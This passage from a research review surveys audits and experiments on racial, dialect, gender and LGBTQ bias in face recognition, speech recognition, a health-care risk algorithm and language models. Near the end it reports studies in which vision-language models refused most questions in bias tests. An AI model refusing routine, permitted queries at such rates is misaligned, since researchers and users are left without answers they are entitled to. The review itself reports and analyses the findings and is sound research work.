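The adjustment could also hide the problem from developers. If Black users avoid African American English when they talk to a device, the company's recordings will contain little of it, and the measured error rate will be lower than if they spoke naturally. If the company trained its next model on those recordings, the model would have few examples of the dialect to learn from. Neither study tested this, but a company could do so by comparing how consenting customers talk to the device and to their families.

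In an experiment reported in *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), Kimi Wenzel and colleagues had 108 Black and white participants use a voice assistant that made either many errors or few. Black participants in the high-error group were more self-conscious than those in the low-error group, and had lower self-esteem and a worse mood. White participants showed no such difference. The researchers controlled the number of errors, so Black participants did not react more strongly simply because they encountered more of them. The same error seems to hurt more when it resembles earlier treatment by people. The experiment can't show how often this happens outside the laboratory or how long the effect lasts.

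### WinoQueer

Virginia Felkner and colleagues built *WinoQueer* (2023), a test for language models, from a community survey. They recruited 295 LGBTQ adults online and asked which stereotypes they had encountered about LGBTQ people in general and about their own identities. They reduced the written answers to short phrases, which they put into sentence templates with common names and pronouns. They then paired each sentence with a copy in which the person was straight or not transgender.

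For example, if a bisexual respondent wrote that people assume bisexuals are greedy, the phrase "are greedy" could produce this pair:

- Bisexual people are greedy.
- Straight people are greedy.

The test compares the probability a model assigns to the words the sentences share, here "people are greedy", after each identity. It leaves out the identity words themselves because a model might rate one sentence as more probable just because "straight" is a more common word than "bisexual". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotype as more probable for the LGBTQ person, so a model with no tendency either way would score about 50%. The set contains 45,540 pairs, and most of the models that Felkner and colleagues tested scored well above 50%.

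This method tests models for stereotypes that people report having heard. The scores are evidence that the models had learned the same associations. The survey answers alone were not evidence about AI, because respondents had heard the stereotypes mostly from people. Asking the community also reduces the risk that researchers will test only the stereotypes they already know. Researchers who aren't asexual, for example, may not know the stereotypes about asexuality.

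The test includes only stereotypes reported by respondents who volunteered online and answered in English, so it may miss stereotypes that are common elsewhere or among people the researchers didn't reach. A high score doesn't mean a model would insult anyone, since texts that reject a stereotype also link it to the group. The models tested, such as BERT and GPT-2, predate today's chatbots and had mostly not gone through post-training.

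### The advisory committee's briefings

In June 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, held a week of online briefings with leaders of marginalised communities. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Exploring the Impact of AI* (2023) lists 19 speakers, among them representatives of the NAACP, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in AI. It makes four findings about Black communities:

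- AI can be a barrier to housing, credit, jobs and education. A lender that uses postcodes, for instance, may disadvantage Black customers because of past and present segregation.
- Police use of AI can lead to heavier surveillance and wrongful arrests, and defendants have few ways to challenge an algorithm.
- Developers have excluded Black people from building AI and from deciding what it is for.
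- The harms are worse for Black people who also belong to another marginalised group. Face recognition is more likely to misidentify dark-skinned Black women, and systems built on binary gender data put Black trans and nonbinary people at greater risk.

The document is a poor record of what the speakers said because it combines their comments with published research and credits only a few points to a particular person. Its footnotes cite Noble's book and newspaper reports on the arrest of Robert Williams, so agreement between the committee and those sources shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The findings are better evidence of which complaints a government body took seriously in 2023.

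The finding about exclusion cites a speaker, Gelyn Watkins of Black in AI, and two books. The committee gives the example of image generators that associated lighter skin with high-paying jobs and darker skin with low-paying ones. Those images are evidence of biased output, but not that more Black developers would have prevented it. Pew's finding that it had too few Black experts to analyse separately is more direct evidence of who works in the field.

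Emily Chi of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice made the most specific proposal that the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee attributes to a speaker. She wanted the government to consult communities about how their data is used, and to let people correct mistakes or opt out of a system. The committee also wanted Asian American communities to be better represented in data sets. Opting out can conflict with that aim, because if many members of a small group opt out, a model has fewer examples to learn from about those who remain.

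## Audits of face recognition, speech recognition and health-care software

In an audit, outsiders test a system on people whose details they know and compare its error rates between groups, which surveys and hearings don't measure. Audits of face-analysis, health-care and speech software published between 2018 and 2020 found large gaps by race or skin colour. The researchers could explain some of those gaps much better than others.

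### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the African and European countries are at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist gave the final rating of each person's skin colour on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge cancer risk. The study counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker. The table shows the share of each group that the programs mislabelled in spring 2017.

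| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the overall accuracy, which ranged from 88% to 94%, would have missed these gaps.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament has darker and lighter members photographed in similar conditions. Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women and no one in the other groups, so poor photographs can't account for most of the gap. There were only about 27 lighter women, however, so the test could easily have missed a low error rate in that group.

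Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men, so dark skin alone doesn't explain the errors on darker women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data. For example, a program trained mostly on women with long hair might label a woman with short hair as male. The companies didn't disclose their training data, so the audit couldn't test this.

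#### The companies' replies and the re-audit

Microsoft balanced its training data and quickly improved its results for Black women, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested all three companies' systems on the same portraits. Each company had released a new version within seven months, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's rate was originally 20.8%, so it must have dropped to about 3% or less.

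Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's program mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%. The contrast suggests that the other three companies improved more because of bad publicity than because of general progress in the industry, although nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier error rates. Those three companies also knew which faces the auditors had used and could have tuned their programs to them.

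Amazon correctly objected that labelling a face by gender is a different task from recognising whose face it is. Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves called for audits of identification. People who quote 34.7% as the error rate of face recognition for Black women are misreading the study.

The ACLU tested identification by using Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with police mugshots. The program wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for police work, and that a mugshot collection with many people of colour would produce more false matches for members of colour. The ACLU answered that the default setting itself made the program dangerous, but Amazon's second point, about the mugshots, is a good one. Separating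 the program's errors from the effect of the collection's make-up requires a much larger test, with known pairs of photographs from every group.

### NIST's results by group

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. For its 2019 study, it ran nearly 200 of them on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people.

A face-recognition program gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. It can falsely match two different people or miss a match between two pictures of one person. To compare groups in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets one threshold per program, at which about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match overall. It then counts false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

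The Federation of American Scientists averaged NIST's March 2025 results for the ten best-performing programs:

| Groups compared | Ratio of false-match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans | about 23 |
| Women to men | about 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20–35 | about 2.9 |

NIST describes the first group in the table as East African. Missed matches differed much less between groups than false matches did. The distinction matters because a false match can lead police to pursue the wrong person, whereas a missed match at a passport gate usually means a delay.

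The gaps are wider for people who belong to several of these groups. The top program wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

These ratios are probably less exact than they look. Small groups give noisy estimates, and the ratio of two noisy estimates is even noisier. Photographs from different countries may come from different cameras. A visa picture filed under the wrong name can look like a false match, and such filing errors may be more common in some countries. People born in West Africa also aren't a representative sample of Black Americans. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists in a private conversation that the gap between racial groups in practice is about 1.5-fold. If he is right, NIST's figures greatly exaggerate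 the problem, but his estimate doesn't come from a published test.

The industry's main defence is that errors are rare. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a program with a false-match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and points out that 0.1% is still small. That is true for unlocking a phone, which takes one comparison, but police search whole collections of photographs. At those rates, comparing a photograph with 10,000 pictures of people from the same group would produce about ten false matches for a Black woman and one for a white man.

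NIST's tests use fairly good photographs, but police often have only a dim still, as in the arrest of Robert Williams. There is some evidence that the gaps in accuracy between groups widen as the pictures get worse. By March 2026 the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, after mistaken face-recognition matches.

#### Whether training data explains the gap

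NIST lists under-representation in the training data as one possible cause of false matches. A program trained on few Black faces may learn that dark skin is distinctive without learning how to tell one Black person from another. Western programs have done better on white faces and East Asian programs on East Asian faces, which fits this explanation.

The Federation of American Scientists examined eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed the gaps by region, sex and age over time, while SenseTime's widened. The faces in NIST's test did not change, so a large gap isn't inevitable. But outsiders don't know whether the three companies that improved changed their data or their training methods, and experiments that trained software on balanced sets of faces have had mixed results.

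### The 2020 speech-recognition audit

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech-to-text programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used recorded interviews with 73 Black speakers from Washington, D.C., Rochester, New York, and the small town of Princeville, North Carolina, and with 42 white speakers from two parts of California. They matched 2,141 clips from each group by the speaker's age and sex and the length of the clip, and compared the programs' transcripts with human transcripts.

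Their measure was the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If someone says "she was living in Rochester then" and the program transcribes this as "she was leaving in Rochester", it has got one word wrong and left one out, making two errors in six words, or 33%.

Across the five speech-recognition programs, the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's program had the lowest rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest average of any group, at 41%. For 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers', the transcripts had more than half as many errors as words, a level at which they could be considered useless.

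#### Pronunciation or wording

Either the grammar or the pronunciation of African American English could cause recognition errors. Speech recognisers of the time generally combined a language model with an acoustic model, which learned from recordings how words sound. Koenecke and colleagues looked for the source of the errors in both models.

The vocabulary of Google's program included at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers said and 98.6% of those the white speakers said, so missing words couldn't explain the gap between the two groups.

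Koenecke and colleagues next measured how predictable the wording was, using the standard measure, perplexity. A perplexity of 45 means that a language model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 45 equally likely next words. The companies' own language models weren't public, so the researchers used three that were. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-2, had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' clips and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers' wording was easier for it to predict.

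GPT-2 was still worse at predicting "he a pastor", which follows the dialect's grammar, than "he's a pastor" (perplexities of 305 and 67). But such grammar was uncommon in the interviews. In a sample of the Black speakers' clips, a linguist counted an average of 3.5 features of African American pronunciation per clip and only 0.5 features of the dialect's grammar. The Black speakers also used fewer different words, which makes speech easier to predict.

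In the most direct test, Koenecke and colleagues compared recordings of 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", each spoken by both a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same sex and about the same age. Although the wording was identical, the error rates for Black speakers were between 1.5 times (Google) and 2.3 times (Apple) those for white speakers, so the difference came from how the words sounded.

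Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause is a shortage of recordings of Black speakers in the training data, but they didn't test this by retraining a program. Some of the gap could be regional, because their Black and white speakers came from opposite sides of the country, or could be due to the recordings, because the Princeville interviews were on cassette tapes from 2004. But error rates rose with the number of dialect features in a clip. In Rochester, where the Black speakers used the fewest, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. This suggests the programs had trouble with the dialect rather than with Black speakers in general.

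The interviewees were talking to a person, so the gap may be smaller when Black users adjust their speech for a device, as participants in a study by Mengesha and colleagues did.

#### A later test in home health care

Companies have replaced the speech recognition programs of 2020, but a gap remained in at least one later test. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) evaluated transcripts of patients talking with nurses during home visits. Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026). The recordings differ too much from those of 2020 to show whether Amazon's service had improved. At these error rates, a nurse couldn't rely on the transcripts for either group, but Black patients' records would be less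 accurate.

### The health-care algorithm

Unlike the other auditors, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), could see the program's inputs and knew exactly what it predicted. American hospitals used it to choose which patients with complex illnesses would get extra nurses and appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues don't name the maker, but a headline in the AI Incident Database about a New York regulator's planned investigation identifies the company as Optum.

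The program gave each patient a risk score. At the large teaching hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the score where automatic enrolment began, Black patients were sicker than white patients, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses compared with 3.8.

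The program predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All of the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport and time off work, as well as distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

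More data from Black patients would not have fixed this. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $8,000 a year and the other's costs $6,200 because she can't easily get to a specialist. Records from a million more patients like her would only reinforce the program's prediction of $6,200. Withholding patients' race from the program didn't help either, because the previous year's bills already reflected the difference in access.

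#### Changing the predicted quantity

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Predicted quantity | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
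| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer the model that predicted cost.

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off for automatic enrolment with sicker Black patients just below it, until the borderline patients in both groups were equally sick. The proportion of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody can know in advance, so 46.5% is an ideal rather than a forecast of what a better program would achieve.

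The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell 84% to 7,758. Omar recounts in *Unabashed Bias* that the company publicly defended the program's accuracy for its original purpose and called on hospitals to make sure that underserved patients got effective care.

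Doctors did little to correct the software's bias when they chose which patients to enroll. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Researchers now use the case to test ways of detecting a poorly chosen target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a method that compares possible targets using a racially balanced sample of only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same hospital problem to examine which facts about a patient a program should use. Extra facts can do harm when the target is a stand-in for what the program is meant to predict. For instance,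 a patient's distance from a clinic may improve a forecast of spending but make the score a worse guide to illness.

### Different faults and different remedies

The three audits point to different faults. The gender-labelling programs probably had too few examples of darker-skinned women, the speech recognisers handled many Black Americans' pronunciation poorly, and the health-care program was designed to predict the wrong thing. Developers could address the first two faults by collecting more photographs and recordings of these groups. More text in African American English would have improved the speech recognisers of 2020 only slightly, and more patient records would not have helped the health-care program.

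The evidence about cause is strongest for the health-care program, because Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the target the program was trained to predict, and the result changed. Microsoft's improvement after it balanced its data is weaker evidence, since outsiders don't know what else the company changed. The speech audit traced the problem to the sound of the words, but it is still an inference that a shortage of recordings caused it. The health-care case is also a data problem in one sense, because the target values are part of the training data. Those values accurately recorded spending, but spending was the wrong measure of patients' health needs.

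## Experiments on how chatbots and image generators portray the groups

Researchers who study how AI systems portray a group rely mostly on paired tests, which change only the group cue in an input, such as a name or a dialect, and compare the outputs. They use this method because a description of a person, unlike a transcript of speech, usually has no correct version to check against. The best-known paired test concerns African American English.

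### The dialect experiment

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. They gave language models 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardized American English, the variety that schools teach. One tweet, which doesn't mention race in either version, starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "cus they be feelin too real". Its translation starts "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and ends "because they feel too real".

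The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says [the text] tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective, they averaged this quantity over the pairs:

log(probability after the African American English version / probability after the standardized version)

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the African American English tweet and 0.2% after its translation, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is positive, so the model links the word more strongly with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things, and got similar results.

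The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, of the words Americans associate with ethnic groups. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five strongest associations for each model.

| Whose associations | With African Americans, named openly | With writers of African American English |
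|---|---|---|
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid | – |
| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive | – |
| GPT-2 (2019) | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4 (2023) | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-4's associations with African Americans were more favourable than those of people in any of the earlier studies, but it associated the dialect with less favourable traits than people named in 1933. The comparison with 1933 isn't quite fair, because the earlier studies asked people openly about a named group. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to ask people today to choose adjectives for the writers of the same tweets.

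The models also matched writers to occupations. They linked African American English most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. The jobs they linked least with it, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree.

In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standardized American English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with Standardized American English. A trial like this has no sensible verdict, so the rates mean little. The gaps between the dialects are more informative, although the unrelated tweets differed in content as well as dialect.

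Hofmann and colleagues tested models on Appalachian English and on garbled text, and concluded that a general penalty for nonstandard dialects or errors couldn't explain their results.

#### Where the prejudice came from

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of post-training by comparing GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives linked openly with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The score for adjectives linked with the dialect, which reflects hidden associations, went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. The gap between open and hidden associations therefore widened because the open ones improved.

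Hofmann and colleagues attribute the bias to pretraining text from the web, which includes parodies of Black speech. They argue that developers filter out openly racist text and train models not to produce it, but that the usual rating data has no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. This explanation fits the results well, but it is an inference because they did not retrain a model on different text.

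### Dialect tests of newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each written in both dialects. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

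| Question | Average change, in percentage points | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the writer intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The largest gaps are the easiest to explain without racial bias, because many people would call a text with "ain't" and "gon'" informal whoever wrote it. A comparison with slang common among white Americans would show how much of the 77-point gap is due to informal wording. Informality explains the gap for intelligence less well. Törnberg also built the texts by systematically applying a list of dialect features. Hofmann and colleagues had found that texts with more such features produce stronger stereotypes, so everyday writing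 with only a few would probably produce smaller gaps.

When only the name revealed race, all of the same 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average, although 18 rated them as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that companies have overcorrected the bias that outsiders check for most often. An auditor who changed only the names could conclude that a model favours Black applicants even if it marks down applicants who write in African American English.

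Chatbots seem to show more dialect bias when they compare people directly, as they do when an employer asks them to rank applicants. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the tweet pairs and had three models score them from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured the gap between the two versions on each trait by dividing the average difference in score by the standard deviation of the differences. When the models scored each tweet separately, the gap for "articulate" was 0.59 to 0.69, which is moderate, and the gap for "determined" was below 0.2. When the models saw both versions together, most gaps grew, and the gaps for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 grew by about half on average.

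When Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model became more biased in the side-by-side test. This result is compatible with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that open mentions of race bring out positive associations, although Kondapally and colleagues present it as contrary. Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans and showed no dialect, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect and still showed the tweet. Post-training may have taught the models to describe a group favorably without reducing their bias against its dialect.

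Some models give unfavourable answers even when asked openly about a group. *Aligning to What?* (2025), which used the same method to study training on human feedback, found unfavourable overt associations with African Americans in every model it tested. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), which tested only 15 sentence pairs, again found that models attached words such as "lazy" and "dirty" to African American English. Claude Haiku and Llama 3.2 did so most strongly.

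*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the models it tested wrote in the dialect, they produced stereotyped material about Black people's upbringings in an extremely positive tone. A program that scores text only for hostility would miss these stereotypes.

### Word associations in models that pass explicit tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar contrast without using dialect. GPT-4 did very well on existing bias tests. For example, when a question about people lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with groups. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and told it to write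 one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word.

To score the gender and science test, they took the share of the girls' words that came from the humanities, added the share of the boys' words that came from science, and subtracted 1. In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to each sex. Five of the girls' subjects were humanities and five of the boys' were sciences, so the score was

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

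An even split of the words between groups scores 0, and a completely stereotyped split scores 1. GPT-4 scored 1 in a run on race, where it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

Bai and colleagues found stereotyped pairings for 19 of 21 topics across eight models. The words "black" and "white" probably exaggerated the score for race, because they are also colours and English uses "black" for bad moods and bad days. The bias was weaker when the test used names of African origin, which have no such second meaning.

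#### The effect of reasoning

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the test with and without these steps on 15 topics where bias had appeared before.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
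| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two models, so reasoning may not explain all of that drop. Claude Opus 4.1 is a cleaner case, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. They found no matching drop for words such as "cause", which has a neutral meaning but often appears near bad things, so reasoning doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. It may let a model apply what post-training taught it about stereotypes, and companies probably differ in what they teach. The change was smallest for "dark" and "light" skin, perhaps because those words have many uses unrelated to people.

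### Sentence completions about gay people and gender

In a 2024 study, UNESCO gave models the start of a sentence, such as "A gay person is", and classified what they wrote next. About 70% of Llama 2's completions and 60% of GPT-2's were negative. GLAAD quotes the Llama 2 figure. Both models are out of date. OpenAI released GPT-2 before companies routinely trained models on human ratings of their answers, and Meta has replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 and Llama 4.

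Later tests gave different results. Bai and colleagues tested eight models, all post-trained on people's ratings, including three chat versions of Llama 2. On average, these models linked gay people with positive words and favoured gay candidates in hypothetical decisions. The results show that the direction of a bias can depend on the test and on post-training, but the tasks differed from UNESCO's, so they don't show how the newer models would complete UNESCO's sentences. Open hostility was also uncommon in QueerAF's chatbot test. Giving UNESCO's prompts to current chatbots would show how much has changed.

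*Gender trouble in language models*, the Oxford study of gender labels and illness, also tested how its 16 models connect gender with the body. The researchers, Franziska Sofia Hafner, Ana Valdivia and Luc Rocher, gave each model openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of endings such as "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". The openings covered ten sex characteristics, including chromosomes and organs. The largest Llama and Mistral models gave "woman" the highest probability for all five female characteristics and "man" for all five male ones. No model shown in the main results gave the highest probability to a word for trans or nonbinary people.

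These pairings are accurate for most people, since most people with a uterus are women. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher object that a model that treats the link as a definition leaves out trans people and women who can't have children. The probabilities alone don't show whether a model treats the link as a definition or as a strong tendency. A better test would be to tell a model that a man has a uterus and check whether it still calls him a man in later sentences.

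Several models gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" lower probabilities than unrelated nouns such as "windscreen", even though "the person is windscreen" makes no sense. The training data apparently contained too few examples of these words for the models to learn that they describe people. The models also associated words for trans people with mental illness, and body dysmorphia was among the three most strongly linked illnesses eight times. This suggests that much of the text containing those words was about diagnoses.

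Larger models tied gender more closely to sex, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between model size and the strength of the link. Hofmann et al. and Bai et al. also found stronger hidden associations in larger models. If the associations come from training text, larger models should show them more strongly, because they usually reproduce the patterns in that text more closely.

### Forced answers and ordinary use

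All these tests make a model choose between options in tasks that most users never request, such as assigning words to "Ben" or "Julia" or deciding from a tweet whether to sentence someone to death. The forced choice can also exaggerate a slight leaning. If a model gives "Ben" a probability of 51% after the word "office" and "Julia" 49%, it will write "Ben" every time when randomness is switched off, and the test will record an extreme stereotype.

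A 2025 study by Kristian Lum and others provides direct evidence for this objection. It compared artificial "trick tests" with realistic writing tasks in English and found no correlation between models' scores on the two, according to *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026).

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models to finish sentences taken from Wikipedia. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never when the instructions were in African American English. Answers to the dialect instructions were slightly closer to Wikipedia's wording but contained more negative material, especially about politics and religion. The dialect wording was artificial, so real Black users may have a different experience.

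Bai and colleagues tried to answer the objection by having GPT-4 make decisions. The model wrote profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then more often recommended the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. The preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports that the word test predicted such choices better than older measures of the associations inside a model. But the correlation is between two artificial tasks, because the researchers designed each decision to match a word test and required the model to give one option to each person.

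The objection is weakest when a language model is used specifically to make forced judgements. Companies and researchers already use language models to label posts as toxic or to rate applicants, with questions much like Törnberg's. A slight leaning that changes the answer from "yes" to "no" can keep an applicant from getting an interview. Tests with résumés and medical cases resemble such decisions even more closely.

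Artificial questions can also understate a bias. Kazemi and colleagues asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Eight models, including GPT-5.1, gave broadly similar answers when asked directly. But when the models wrote material for films, podcasts and other media about a person doing the same tasks, the characters shifted towards men by 0.72 on a scale from −2 to 2, equivalent to changing 18 of every 100 characters from women to men. The shift was clear in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but in English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria it was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

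About 75% of the characters in film and television are men, and the models' output approached that figure. Training on scripts and stories would explain this, though the study didn't retrain a model to test it. Kazemi and colleagues also cite Western studies that found the opposite bias, with models putting women in stories more often than men.

#### Rewriting a text

In *ProText*, Apple researchers Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) collected 640 short English texts from 100 writers and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite them as journalism or humour. They counted an error if the rewrite changed someone's gender or added a gendered pronoun that the original didn't support.

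When the original used "he" or "she", the models got the pronoun wrong less than 5% of the time. Errors were common when the original used "they" or no pronoun, and these errors followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral terms such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she". Some of the counted errors are debatable. For example, GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" in a text about a Mrs. Thompson, as many human editors might.

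The clearest examples concern sexual orientation. A text in which Eli Thompson cooks dinner "for the husband" was rewritten to say "her husband", although Eli is usually a man's name. In another text, the writer looks forward to calling Kelsey "my wife". Gemini's rewrite had the writer say that Kelsey would "make an honest man out of me", although the original never said that the writer was a man. Both rewrites assume that the couple is a man and a woman. Such errors were rare. Together with other mistakes outside the main count, they affected 2.2% of the data.

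#### Photographs and generated images

Models that accept pictures are difficult to test for bias because they often refuse questions about the people shown. Refusing prevents one kind of harm, but it leaves researchers with no answers to compare. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100% of prompts sampled from four earlier bias tests, and GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97%.

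Hirota and colleagues at Nvidia avoided refusals by asking about something other than the person in the photograph. They attached a picture of a face with the note "I've attached my photo" and asked for a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a term or an answer to an exam question. No model refused in the sample they checked. In all 20 models, the content of the stories varied with the photograph. More characters were mechanics when the photograph showed a man, nurses when it showed a woman, health workers when it showed a Black person and lawyers when it showed a white person.

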